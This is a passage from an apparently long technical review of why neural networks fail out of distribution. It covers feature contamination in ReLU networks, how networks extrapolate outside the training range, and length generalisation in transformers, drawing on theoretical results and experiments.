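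Consider a neuron with output weight +1/m early in training, when the outputs are still close to zero and every example has some loss. For each example on which the neuron fires, gradient descent adds (η/m) · y · x to its weights. Examples on which it does not fire leave it unchanged. Let μ be the average strength of a background feature. A linear neuron has no threshold, so every example counts, and the average change in its weight on that feature is

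(η/m) · (½ · μ − ½ · μ) = 0.

The positive examples push the weight up and the negative ones push it down by the same amount. Now suppose that a ReLU neuron fires on 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones. The average change is

(η/m) · (½ · 0.8μ − ½ · 0.2μ) = (η/m) · 0.3μ.

This assumes that firing is independent of the strength of any single feature, which is nearly true when there are many features. The background feature still does not help predict the label, but the neuron does not fire on most of the examples that would have cancelled the growth of its weight on that feature.

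For a core feature, the sign of the label appears twice in the product y · x and cancels, so examples of both classes push the weight in the same direction. With the same average strength μ, the weight changes by (η/m) · (½ · 0.8μ + ½ · 0.2μ) = (η/m) · 0.5μ. The next table gives the growth rates in units of ημ/m.

| Neuron fires on positives / negatives | Growth on a core feature | Growth on a background feature |
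|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The random starting weights make some neurons respond slightly more to one class than to the other. As such a neuron's core weights grow, it fires more often on that class and less often on the other. This makes its background weights grow faster. A neuron with output weight +1/m eventually fires almost only on positive examples. Core and background features are always positive in those examples, so the updates do not distinguish between them. Neurons with output weight −1/m go through the same process with the classes exchanged, and also end up with positive weights on the background features.

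### What the shift does to the output

The background weights do no harm on ID data. They strengthen the response of whichever neurons fire, which raises the margin for both classes. Suppose there are as many background features as core features. For a typical positive example, suppose also that the core features contribute 0.75 to the output and the background features contribute 0.45, which is the ratio in the middle row of the table. The output is then 1.2 and the loss is zero. Reversing the background reduces the output to 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, and the loss rises to 0.70.

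If the two contributions are 0.6 each, as in the last row, the reversed background completely cancels the core features. The neurons stop firing and the output drops to about zero for both classes, even though the core features are just as strong as before. A new last layer, which worked on Waterbirds, could not help here because it can only reweight neurons that still respond.

The theorem shows that, for wide networks and large numbers of features, the ID loss approaches zero while the OOD loss remains of constant order, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability over the starting weights. In a linear network trained on the same data, the background weights stay about as small as they started.

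Besides the structured features and the fixed output weights, the proof assumes small learning rates, large fresh batches at every step and somewhat fewer background features than core ones. It also includes weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, but this is too weak to remove the contamination. The theorem is about the loss, so it proves that the network loses its margin but not that it misclassifies most OOD inputs. In the example above, an output of 0.30 has a high loss but still the correct sign.

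Small simulations agree with the theory. With 32 features of each kind and 256 neurons, the ReLU network's ID loss soon approached zero while its OOD loss stayed high, and the linear network did well on both. The same happened when Zhang and colleagues trained the networks to output the strengths of the core features directly, a small-scale version of the distillation experiment. The networks still picked up the background features when the team tried a non-linear relationship between core features and label, three other activation functions, trainable output weights and a different optimiser.

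### Evidence from deeper networks

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the same process in the distilled CLIP students. The neurons of a trained student responded more selectively to particular classes than those of an untrained network, as the theory requires, and this selectivity decreased on OOD images. But uneven firing alone is weak evidence of this process, because firing rates in the later blocks of the ResNet and in all blocks of the ViT were already uneven before training.

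They also made heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to a student's prediction. The main object contributed most on ID images but less on OOD ones, including images where the researchers had changed only the style. Contamination would produce this pattern, since a shifted background lowers the activity of neurons that respond to the object, but other mechanisms could produce it too.

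The most direct test added the same brick-red border to CIFAR-10 images of every class. A ResNet trained on these images learned features with visibly different colours from those it learned without the border. This suggests that an irrelevant feature can enter a deep network's representation, but the comparison was only visual and did not measure how much changing the border would reduce accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with tinted images of cats and dogs comes closer to measuring this, but their explanation for the lost accuracy does not require uneven firing.

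No known intervention removes contamination from a deep network and restores its OOD accuracy. In the theoretical model, restricting weight updates to the directions of the core features would probably work, but nobody knows how to find those directions in real images without being told what the core features are.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps because it puts irrelevant features in separate directions of the representation. In a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, a linear classifier using CLIP's representations identified the style with an error of 0.06% or 0.19%, depending on the version of CLIP. With representations from a ResNet-50 trained on the first three styles, the error was 1.02%. CLIP was also more accurate on the sketches (91.6% and 85.7%, against 76.5%). But it had probably trained on many sketches, so this comparison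 doesn't show how much of its advantage came from representing style separately. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that when CLIP generalises well to new combinations of style and object, it shares more of its internal features between styles. This is compatible with the conjecture, because a network can represent "dog" the same way across styles and record the style separately.

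No one seems to have independently replicated or directly rebutted feature contamination. In related theory, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows how a student can fail when its teacher relies on features that the student cannot represent. That problem should not arise for Zhang and colleagues' students, which had the same architectures as their teachers.

### What a defender of spurious correlation can reply

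In the theoretical model, the background is independent of the label, so there is no spurious correlation to break. Balancing the groups, which worked on Waterbirds, would change nothing. The failure in this model therefore refutes the claim that every OOD failure comes from a spurious correlation, at least for two-layer networks.

One reply is to widen the definition of "spurious" so that feature contamination counts as a spurious-feature problem too. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) already uses the word for features that are independent of the task, and studies how networks memorise them along with individual training examples. But under the wider definition, the explanation loses what made it useful, its prediction of a cure.

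A better reply is that the correlation exists inside the network. A neuron that fires mostly on positive examples passes the background on mostly for those examples, so the background signal that gets through correlates with the label. The figure of 0.3μ measures this correlation. However, the correlation comes from the activation function and the course of training, and a linear network trained on the same data does not develop it. So even if this reply is right, the data alone do not explain the failure.

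The defender can also point out that the theoretical shift is severe, as the background features take values that never occurred in training. Adding examples with negative backgrounds would bring the average strength μ, and with it the unwanted growth, towards zero. Missing coverage therefore explains this failure as well as the training process does. Simplicity bias does not explain it, since the correct rule is linear and no more complex than the one the network learns. The architecture can also represent the correct rule, since pairs of neurons can compute any linear function (ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u) and ignore the background. Gradient descent fails to reach those weights from nearly all starting weights, so a different random seed would not help.

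The strongest argument for spurious correlation as the main explanation concerns how often each kind of failure occurs in practice. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks on a task where the label is the XOR of input bits. When a simple shortcut correlates with the label, the networks fail to learn the task from a number of examples that would otherwise be enough, so spurious correlation is a provable cause of failure in this type of network too. It may also be more common than it appears from average scores. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) examined benchmarks where networks with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, which many researchers take as a sign that spurious correlations are rare. The pattern often came from pooling different kinds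 of OOD images and did not hold within coherent subsets of them. Nobody has yet measured what share of the OOD errors on such benchmarks comes from feature contamination.

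## Predicting outside the range of the training inputs

A network can also fail when its only input is a single number, with no background to rely on. Suppose it trains on examples of y = x² with x between −1 and 1. It will probably fit the curve almost perfectly on that interval. Its output at x = 3 is wrong but fairly predictable, even though no training example determines it.

### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

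A hidden neuron in a ReLU network computes ReLU(wx + b). Its graph is straight on either side of x = −b/w, the point where the neuron switches on or off. The network adds up many of these outputs, so its own graph is a chain of straight segments. Extra layers add segments, but the number stays finite, and beyond the last bend the graph is a straight line. With several inputs, the same holds along every ray, a half-line that starts at the origin.

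The line could still begin far from the training data, because a network could have bends there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it begins early in an idealised case, an infinitely wide two-layer network trained with infinitely small steps. Going out a distance of order 1/ε is enough to bring the slope along a ray within ε of its final value.

They also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers, in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they fitted a straight line to the predictions along each of 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training data. The line's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. A line fitted to x² over a similar stretch has an R² of roughly 0.95, so the predictions were clearly straighter than the function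 the networks were trained on.

At x = 1, the curve y = x² has height 1 and slope 2. A network that continues at that slope computes

f(x) = 1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1,

and its error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)².

| x | Network | Truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 | 81 |

A real network's last segment starts a little inside the interval, and its slope is slightly less than 2. If it runs from 0.8 to 1, its slope is 1.8 and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.6. More examples from the same interval would move this prediction towards 5, not towards the correct value of 9. Training on [−3, 3] would correct the prediction at x = 3, but the network would then continue from the new edge at a slope of 6 and predict 51 at x = 10 instead of the correct 100.

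ReLU networks can extrapolate well only on functions that are nearly straight along every ray from the origin. In the experiments, they extrapolated badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did well on |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which has bends but is straight along each of these rays.

A network can fail to extrapolate even a linear function if the training data leave out some directions. The functions x and ReLU(x) are equal for every positive x but differ for every negative x, so positive examples fit both. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the training distribution includes every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values, or held one constant, as with the red pixel, the errors outside the training range were much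 larger.

### Changing the activation function, the inputs or the architecture

The straight line comes from ReLU, and networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Tanh flattens out towards −1 and 1, so a network built from it eventually levels off. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. A tanh network could continue a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough, but it could not continue other functions. A two-layer network with x² as its activation function extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

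Another remedy is to compute the non-linear part of the problem in advance. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of several bodies under gravity. The acceleration one body causes in another depends on the first body's mass and, non-linearly, on the distance between them. When the inputs were only masses, positions and velocities, the networks extrapolated badly to new masses and distances. They extrapolated better when the researchers added an input for each pair of bodies, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This input is calculated from the existing ones, and it leaves the networks only a nearly linear function to learn.

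The architecture can also supply the non-linear step. A graph neural network takes in a set of nodes joined by links. It repeatedly updates each node by applying a small network to each of its neighbours and combining the results, usually by adding them. To find shortest paths, a standard algorithm repeats the update

distance(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [distance(v) + length of the link from v to u].

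If the graph network takes a minimum where the algorithm does, its small network only has to learn an addition, which is linear. If it takes a sum instead, the small network has to learn a nonlinear function to make up for the missing minimum. Only the version with the minimum extrapolated well to graphs with new sizes, structures and link lengths, though the choice mattered much less on graphs like the training ones.

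Errors also depended on the training graphs. In a related task, finding the largest number of links at any node, a network with a built-in maximum operation had higher errors if it was trained only on graphs such as rings, where every node has the same number of links.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that their networks' predictions moved towards a constant as images and texts became less like the training data. This looks like the opposite of following a sloping line, which grows without limit. The constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if used for every input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for regression with squared error, it is the average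 label.

The study covers eight datasets, with shifts such as corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other users. The researchers measured each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the optimal constant. The evidence from the reviews is weaker, because the researchers kept only shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify.

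Some of the networks also predicted the variance of their own errors, and that variance grew as the inputs shifted. This suggests that the outputs move towards the optimal constant rather than simply shrinking towards zero. The optimal constant has a high variance because a guess made without the input is uncertain.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the network's internal features. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds biases b, which do not depend on the input. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those in which the features of training inputs lie. Suppose a neuron computes 2φ₁ + 0 · φ₂ + b. The features of a training image with φ = (3, 0) contribute 6 to this sum. Those of a corrupted image with φ = (1, 2.8) have almost the same length but contribute only 2. These losses accumulate over several layers until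 the biases largely determine the output.

Measurements on networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agree with this. In the later layers, Wφ was smaller for shifted inputs, and less of φ lay in the directions to which W responds. On digits and CIFAR-10, setting the features in a late layer to zero gave an output close to the optimal constant. It is less clear why the biases should add up to that constant. For a simplified network with a single bias, Kang and colleagues prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples with the smallest margin. The bias therefore reflects the balance of the classes only if those examples do.

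The drift can make errors less harmful, though it does not make the predictions correct. In one task with ten classes, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. Always choosing the same class would earn 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. Networks trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the images got noisier. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in their training data.

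### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly concern different shifts. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c as well:

f(cx) = c · f(x).

A network's output depends on both the length and the direction of its input. Xu and colleagues increased the length, testing networks with one, two or eight inputs at up to 20 times the training range. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images and texts, and they limited the input's length to 1 in their theory. A network's output can change steeply as the input gets longer in one direction, while the network gives almost no response to a sketch whose features lie in an unfamiliar direction.

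The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report support this reading. When they altered digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces also moved away from the constant when they added speckled noise, but moved towards it when they blurred the faces. In both exceptions the internal features grew instead of shrinking. The network gave the speckled faces higher ages, and the researchers suspect that it treated rough texture as wrinkles. Whether predictions move towards the constant therefore seems to depend on how strongly the features respond to an input, which the input's strangeness alone does not determine. Nobody has a rule that predicts this response for a new corruption. Enlarging and restyling the same images separately would test the reconciliation directly, but neither study did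 this.

A formula for how training builds up a prediction helps to connect the cases. Pedro Domingos derived it in 2020 for gradient descent with very small steps, and Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to stochastic training. For N training examples it gives

f(x) after training = f(x) before training − (1/N) · Σₙ ∫ K(x, xₙ) · ℓ′ₙ dt.

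Here ℓ′ₙ is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output. K(x, xₙ) is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and at xₙ. An example therefore affects the prediction at x only to the extent that the two gradients align.

For a neuron a · ReLU(wx + b) that fires at x, the gradient with respect to a, w and b is (wx + b, ax, a). Each entry is linear in x or constant, so each training example adds a straight line to the prediction far from the data. For a tanh neuron, the gradient approaches (±1, 0, 0), so each example adds a constant. When a classifier's last-layer features shrink to almost zero, only the gradient for that layer's biases remains, and it is the same for every input. The proof for stochastic training excludes ReLU because it assumes smooth activation functions, but the calculation shows how the same training rule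 can produce a line in one network and a constant in another.

### Many processes fit the same window

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that even a better method could not find the right continuation from the training data alone, because infinitely many data-generating processes fit the same training window. This is the continuous counterpart of the sixteen rules. If f fits the data up to an edge at b, then f(x) + r · max(0, x − b) fits them equally well for any number r. By choosing r, we can make the prediction at any point beyond the edge as large or small as we like.

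Processes that differ slightly inside the window are also hard to tell apart if the data are noisy. Suppose two candidates differ by ε on average (as a root mean square), the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n examples. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the candidates, any method of choosing between them is right with a probability of at most

Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.071 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 62% for 20 examples, 84% for 200 and 99.9% for 2,000. So more data can separate processes that differ a little inside the window, but no amount can separate those that are identical there.

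The main example compares sin x with the first five terms of its Taylor series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A tanh network trained on the sine between −π and π had an error of 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π, relative to the average size of the target. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 100%. A network trained on the polynomial matched neither function outside the training range.

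When the network received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error beyond the window fell to 0.3%. Sin x and cos x are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and every x beyond the window corresponds to a point that the training inputs already covered.

Correct features did not always help this much. In a second task, the target was x², with noisy training data from [1, 2] and tests up to 10. A third task was to predict the orbital periods of real planets from their distance from their star and the star's mass. The training planets were closer to their star than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the test planets were further out. Taking logarithms makes both relationships linear.

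| Target | Inputs | Model | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Raw | Neural network | 1.2% | 85.1% |
| x² | Logarithms | Neural network | 1.4% | 83.3% |
| x² | Logarithms | Linear regression | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Orbital period | Raw | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Orbital period | Logarithms | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Orbital period | Logarithms | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

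Even after taking logarithms, the test inputs are outside the training range, so the model must extend a straight line beyond the training data. Linear regression does this, but these networks did not.

Partly correct features can lead to larger errors outside the training range than raw inputs do. In a task where four angles interact, the error outside the range was 0.009 with the correct features for all four angles, 0.535 with the correct features for three, and 0.353 with raw inputs. In a version with two angles, features with a frequency 10% too low gave a smaller error than the exact features inside the range (0.004 against 0.008) but a larger one outside it (0.258 against 0.008).

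Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also suit the features and the data must cover the feature space. However, the evidence on coverage concerns a lack of data that makes a network fail ordinary tests as well. With exact features for the four angles, R² beyond the window rose from 0.66 with 256 examples to 0.99 with 625, but R² inside the window rose equally.

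The right inputs are also not always necessary, because the model can supply what the inputs lack. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine from raw values with an error of 8.9%. It also continued the polynomial as a sine, so its success came from a prior bias towards waves.

A few examples from just outside the training range make it easier to choose between candidate features. In 300 trials with the sine, choosing with such examples led to the right features every time. Cross-validation within the training range, which tests each candidate on held-out parts of the training data, led to the right features in 244 trials.

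### Which explanations fit

A network's architecture is the best explanation for which wrong answer it gives outside the training range. No finite ReLU network can represent x² on the whole number line. Changing the activation function, the input features or the way a graph network combines information from neighbouring nodes changes how the network extrapolates from the same data. Unlike most explanations of OOD failure, architecture can be used to predict the error in advance, at least for simple networks. It does not explain failures on linear functions when the training inputs don't cover every direction. In that case a ReLU network can represent the right function, but other functions fit the data equally well.

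The lack of training inputs around x = 3 explains why the network can be wrong there, but, as with the red pixel, it doesn't explain why the network predicts about 5. Training on a wider range of inputs only moves the edge of the range outwards, and the network can still be wrong beyond it.

Attributing the straight line to a simplicity bias adds little to the explanation from architecture. If simplicity is measured by the number of linear segments, the measure would have to change with the activation function, because a tanh network levels off and a network that uses squares as its activation function keeps curving. Random seeds matter little in the sine experiment, where the error of 155.9% varied by only 4 percentage points across three runs.

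The x² example involves no spurious correlation, because the only input is x, which determines y by the same rule inside and outside the training interval. However, Xu and colleagues suggest that some spurious correlations may be cases where the training data don't cover some directions in the input space. If the training images show camels only in deserts, for example, the network has to extrapolate to recognise a camel on grass.

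## Transformers that fail on longer inputs

Input length can fall outside the training range, just as x did in the previous section. A transformer that has learned to add short numbers may fail on longer ones, although the rules of addition stay the same. Length generalisation means performing correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Transformers achieve it on some tasks but fail on others that look just as easy, so an explanation has to account for both the successes and the failures.

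### Attention and position

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words or single digits, and represents each one as a vector. Its layers update these vectors through attention. For each position i, a layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the vector there. The token at position i then receives a weighted average of the values at other positions, where position j has the weight

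exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

The same learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values at every position, so one set of weights defines a function for inputs of any length. In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. These models generate their answers one token at a time, adding each token to the input before predicting the next.

The weights in this formula depend on what the vectors contain, so most transformers need a position encoding to keep track of order. An absolute encoding adds a different learned vector at each position. A relative encoding makes the attention weight depend on the distance between two tokens.

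### Addition with more digits

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers of up to five digits. Unlike most language models, these transformers produced all the digits of the answer at once. Every model was 100% accurate on new sums of the training length. The next table gives their accuracy on longer numbers, averaged over three random seeds.

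| Position encoding | Model size | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Base | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute | Large | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative (keys) | Base | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| Relative (keys) | Large | 98.9% | 74.6% | 47.3% | 0.4% |
| Relative (keys and queries) | Base | 96.8% | 81.1% | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| Relative (keys and queries) | Large | 100% | 99.6% | 88.2% | 19.2% |

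With an absolute encoding, one extra digit reduced accuracy from 100% to about 2%. Jelassi and colleagues explain that such a model has to learn the rules of addition separately for each position, so it has not learned how to handle a digit in sixth place. With a relative encoding, it can apply the same rule at every position. Padding made this easier by filling the unused places in each number, so the two numbers were equally long and their tens digits were always the same distance apart.

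Relative encodings did not help with multiplication. Models trained on five-digit numbers times three-digit numbers failed on longer ones. Including 50 examples with 35-digit numbers in a training set of 5,000 enabled the models to multiply 35-digit numbers. This is not length generalisation in the strict sense, because the training set then included the longer length. But so few examples could not have taught multiplication by themselves, which suggests that the models learned most of what they needed from the short examples.

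### Programs that work at every length

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, looked for a rule to predict which tasks transformers can generalise on to longer inputs. One such task is counting, where the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. The task can be solved by a simple program whose steps don't depend on the length of the sequence. The program writes the first number, then keeps adding 1 and writing the result until it reaches the second number.

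Zhou and colleagues decided which programs are simple for a transformer using RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In their restricted version, RASP-L, a program can compare two position numbers or move to the next or previous position, but it cannot, for example, divide a position number by two. Each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one transformer layer.

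They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect ID accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The researchers wrote short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string of distinct symbols. Transformers generalised on all four tasks. They failed on three tasks for which the researchers had no such program: addition, copying with repeated symbols, and parity (whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s). On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. The third condition also mattered, since transformers trained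 on counting sequences of one fixed length did not generalise.

### Copying with and without repeats

Suppose a transformer has to copy the string "a c d b". After writing "a c", it can find the next symbol by looking for "c" in the original string and copying the symbol that follows, "d". Transformers easily learn this operation, which researchers call an induction head. It works at any length if all the symbols are distinct, and models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly.

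The same method fails on the string "a b b a b". After writing "a b", the model would look for an earlier "b" and find three in the original string. The first is followed by "b", the second by "a", and the third ends the string, so the current symbol no longer determines the next one.

The model could match the last few symbols instead of only the last one, but no fixed number is enough for strings of every length. With two symbols, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences of five. A string of 50 symbols contains 46 overlapping sequences of five, so at least one must occur twice, and a match may not identify which occurrence to continue from. The other method is to calculate the next symbol's position from the current position and the string's length, but RASP-L excludes this kind of arithmetic. In the experiments, transformers trained on strings of two repeating symbols did not generalise to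 longer ones.

### Another measure of simplicity

The RASP-L conjecture is a form of simplicity bias, with program length as the measure of simplicity. Zhou and colleagues compared this measure with the low-degree measure that Abbe and colleagues used. They trained a transformer to output 1 if all 20 input bits were 1, and 0 otherwise, on data where the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree function that fits this data ignores those five bits, so it wrongly outputs 1 when the first 15 bits are all 1 and any of the last five is 0. The transformer got all the test inputs right, including those with a 0 among the last five bits.

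A one-line RASP-L program that searches the input for a 0 explains this result. For a transformer, searching everywhere is simpler than searching everywhere except the last five places. Zhou and colleagues note that this does not hold for ordinary fully connected networks. Simplicity explains this case as it does the red pixel example, but here the right rule uses the frozen inputs. A measure of simplicity can predict this only if it takes the architecture into account.

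However, the conjecture is partly informal. Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable. The designers of RASP-L also left out operations they expected transformers to have trouble learning, so the measure is not wholly independent of the failures it explains. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also objects that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

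### A formal version

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that can process inputs of up to n tokens and give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible among these. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of position-based attention, including attention between distant positions.

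The theorem concerns tasks that one fixed algorithm can solve at every length, using position only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, or the distance to nearby tokens. For such a task, there is some length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, any transformer the learner chooses is right on all inputs of up to n tokens. This is because the bound on complexity leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes its first error at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include all those errors, only right algorithms remain.

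Huang and colleagues used a language called C-RASP to find out which tasks qualify. Its programs count positions with a given property and compare the counts. For example, a program can check whether a string contains more a's than b's. The theorem covers every C-RASP program with this limited use of position. No such program can solve parity, copy arbitrary strings, or add numbers of arbitrary length.

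The proof for copying relies on a limit on how much information can pass from the first half of an input to the second. In the transformers that the theorem covers, the limit for a first half of N tokens is C · log₂ N bits, where C is fixed for each transformer. Copying N arbitrary bits requires all N to pass. If C is 100, the limit is 664 bits when N is 100, which is more than enough, but it is still under 2,000 bits when N is a million. A transformer can therefore copy short strings perfectly without having an algorithm that works for long ones.

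Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, where the model has to track which symbols may come next under a fixed rule. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. The next table gives examples.

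| Task or rule | C-RASP program | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy distinct symbols | Yes | Succeeds |
| Copy with repeats | None | Fails |
| A string of a's has even length | Yes, using odd and even positions | Succeeds with a position encoding |
| The number of 1s is even | None | Fails |
| The last symbol other than e is b | None | Fails |

The last rule is easy for a program that reads from left to right and stores one symbol. A C-RASP program can count all earlier symbols or look back a fixed distance, but the symbol it needs may be any distance away.

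These results are strong evidence for the theory, but the researchers tried increasingly complex training settings until one did well on lengths of up to 100. The experiments therefore show that transformers can generalise in some training setting when a C-RASP program exists, but not that they will in an arbitrary one. For learners trained on lengths up to n/2 and tested up to n, the theorem guarantees success on tasks with a program but does not rule it out on tasks without one.

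### How long the training strings must be

The theorem gives no estimate of N₀. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program to be learned for C-RASP in general, even for programs with only two levels of counting. To be sufficient, the length must allow any two programs of up to that size that behave differently to be told apart by at least one training string.

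The proof relies on the result that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. For any equation, one can construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program accepts no strings. If the necessary training length could be calculated, checking all strings up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution, so no algorithm can calculate that length for all programs.

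For transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits, Yang and colleagues do show that strings of length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and that in the worst case at least one string of exponential length is necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a polynomial bound on the length of the strings in compressed form, where a long repetition counts as a short expression, but the uncompressed strings can still be long.

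Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also took the number of training strings into account. For N random strings of up to K symbols, the error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by

N · P(K).

Here P(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a success probability of 1 divided by the number of different symbols. C is a length that depends on the task and the size of the transformers. With two different symbols and C = 15, P(K) is about 0.00003 for K = 15, 0.02 for K = 20, 0.57 for K = 30 and almost 1 for K = 60. Lengthening the training strings from 15 to 30 symbols therefore reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of almost 19,000, while lengthening them from 30 to 60 reduces it by less than half. Their experiments also found that, for a fixed number of tokens,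 training on longer strings can work much better than training on more strings.

### What the theorems assume about the learner

Gradient descent need not behave like any of the learners in these theorems. The idealised learner of Huang and colleagues fits every input up to a given length and finds a solution that nearly minimises a specified measure. Real training uses only a sample of those inputs, and transformers sometimes cannot fit even that sample when the task is parity. Ordinary training also does not explicitly penalise attention between distant positions, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual starting weights have a similar effect.

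The theorem also multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which ordinary attention does not do. Suppose the score of the relevant token is 5 higher than that of every other token. Without the scaling, its attention weight among n tokens is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1),

which is 75% for 50 tokens, 50% for 150 and 13% for 1,000. The model's attention can thus become diluted on long inputs even if its scores still favour the right token. With the scaling, a score difference of 2 is enough for a weight of 98% at 50 tokens and more than 99% at 150.

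Yang and colleagues also assume a learner that fits all strings up to the training length, and argue that learning should be even harder for gradient descent on limited data. But their bounds concern the hardest programs of a given size, and a learner with a suitable bias may do much better on ordinary tasks, as the successful experiments suggest. Henry and colleagues model such a bias with a learner that draws random weights until some fit the training data. This learner favours functions that many settings of the weights produce. It is only a stand-in for gradient descent, and their theorem also assumes that the transformer has no position encoding and is at least as large as one that computes the right function.

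### Changing the format and the position encoding

If the RASP-L conjecture is right, changing how a task's input and output are written should make the task easier. Addition is awkward because the model has to find the matching digits in both numbers, and because the carry moves from right to left while the model writes from left to right. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues labelled the digits, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They could also reverse the answer so that the model wrote the last digit first.

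With labels, transformers generalised on random sums written in normal or reversed order. Random sums rarely have long carries, however. On sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry runs through every digit, transformers generalised only with the reversed order. The normal order also worked when the training data included many more long carries, so the format and the variety of the data can partly make up for each other.

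Writing out intermediate steps on a scratchpad helped with parity. The model wrote down after each 1 whether the count so far was even or odd, which replaced one long calculation with many short ones. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, every model scored perfectly on strings of 50. But the model got worse at finding the most frequent symbol when it used a scratchpad whose contents were hard to compute.

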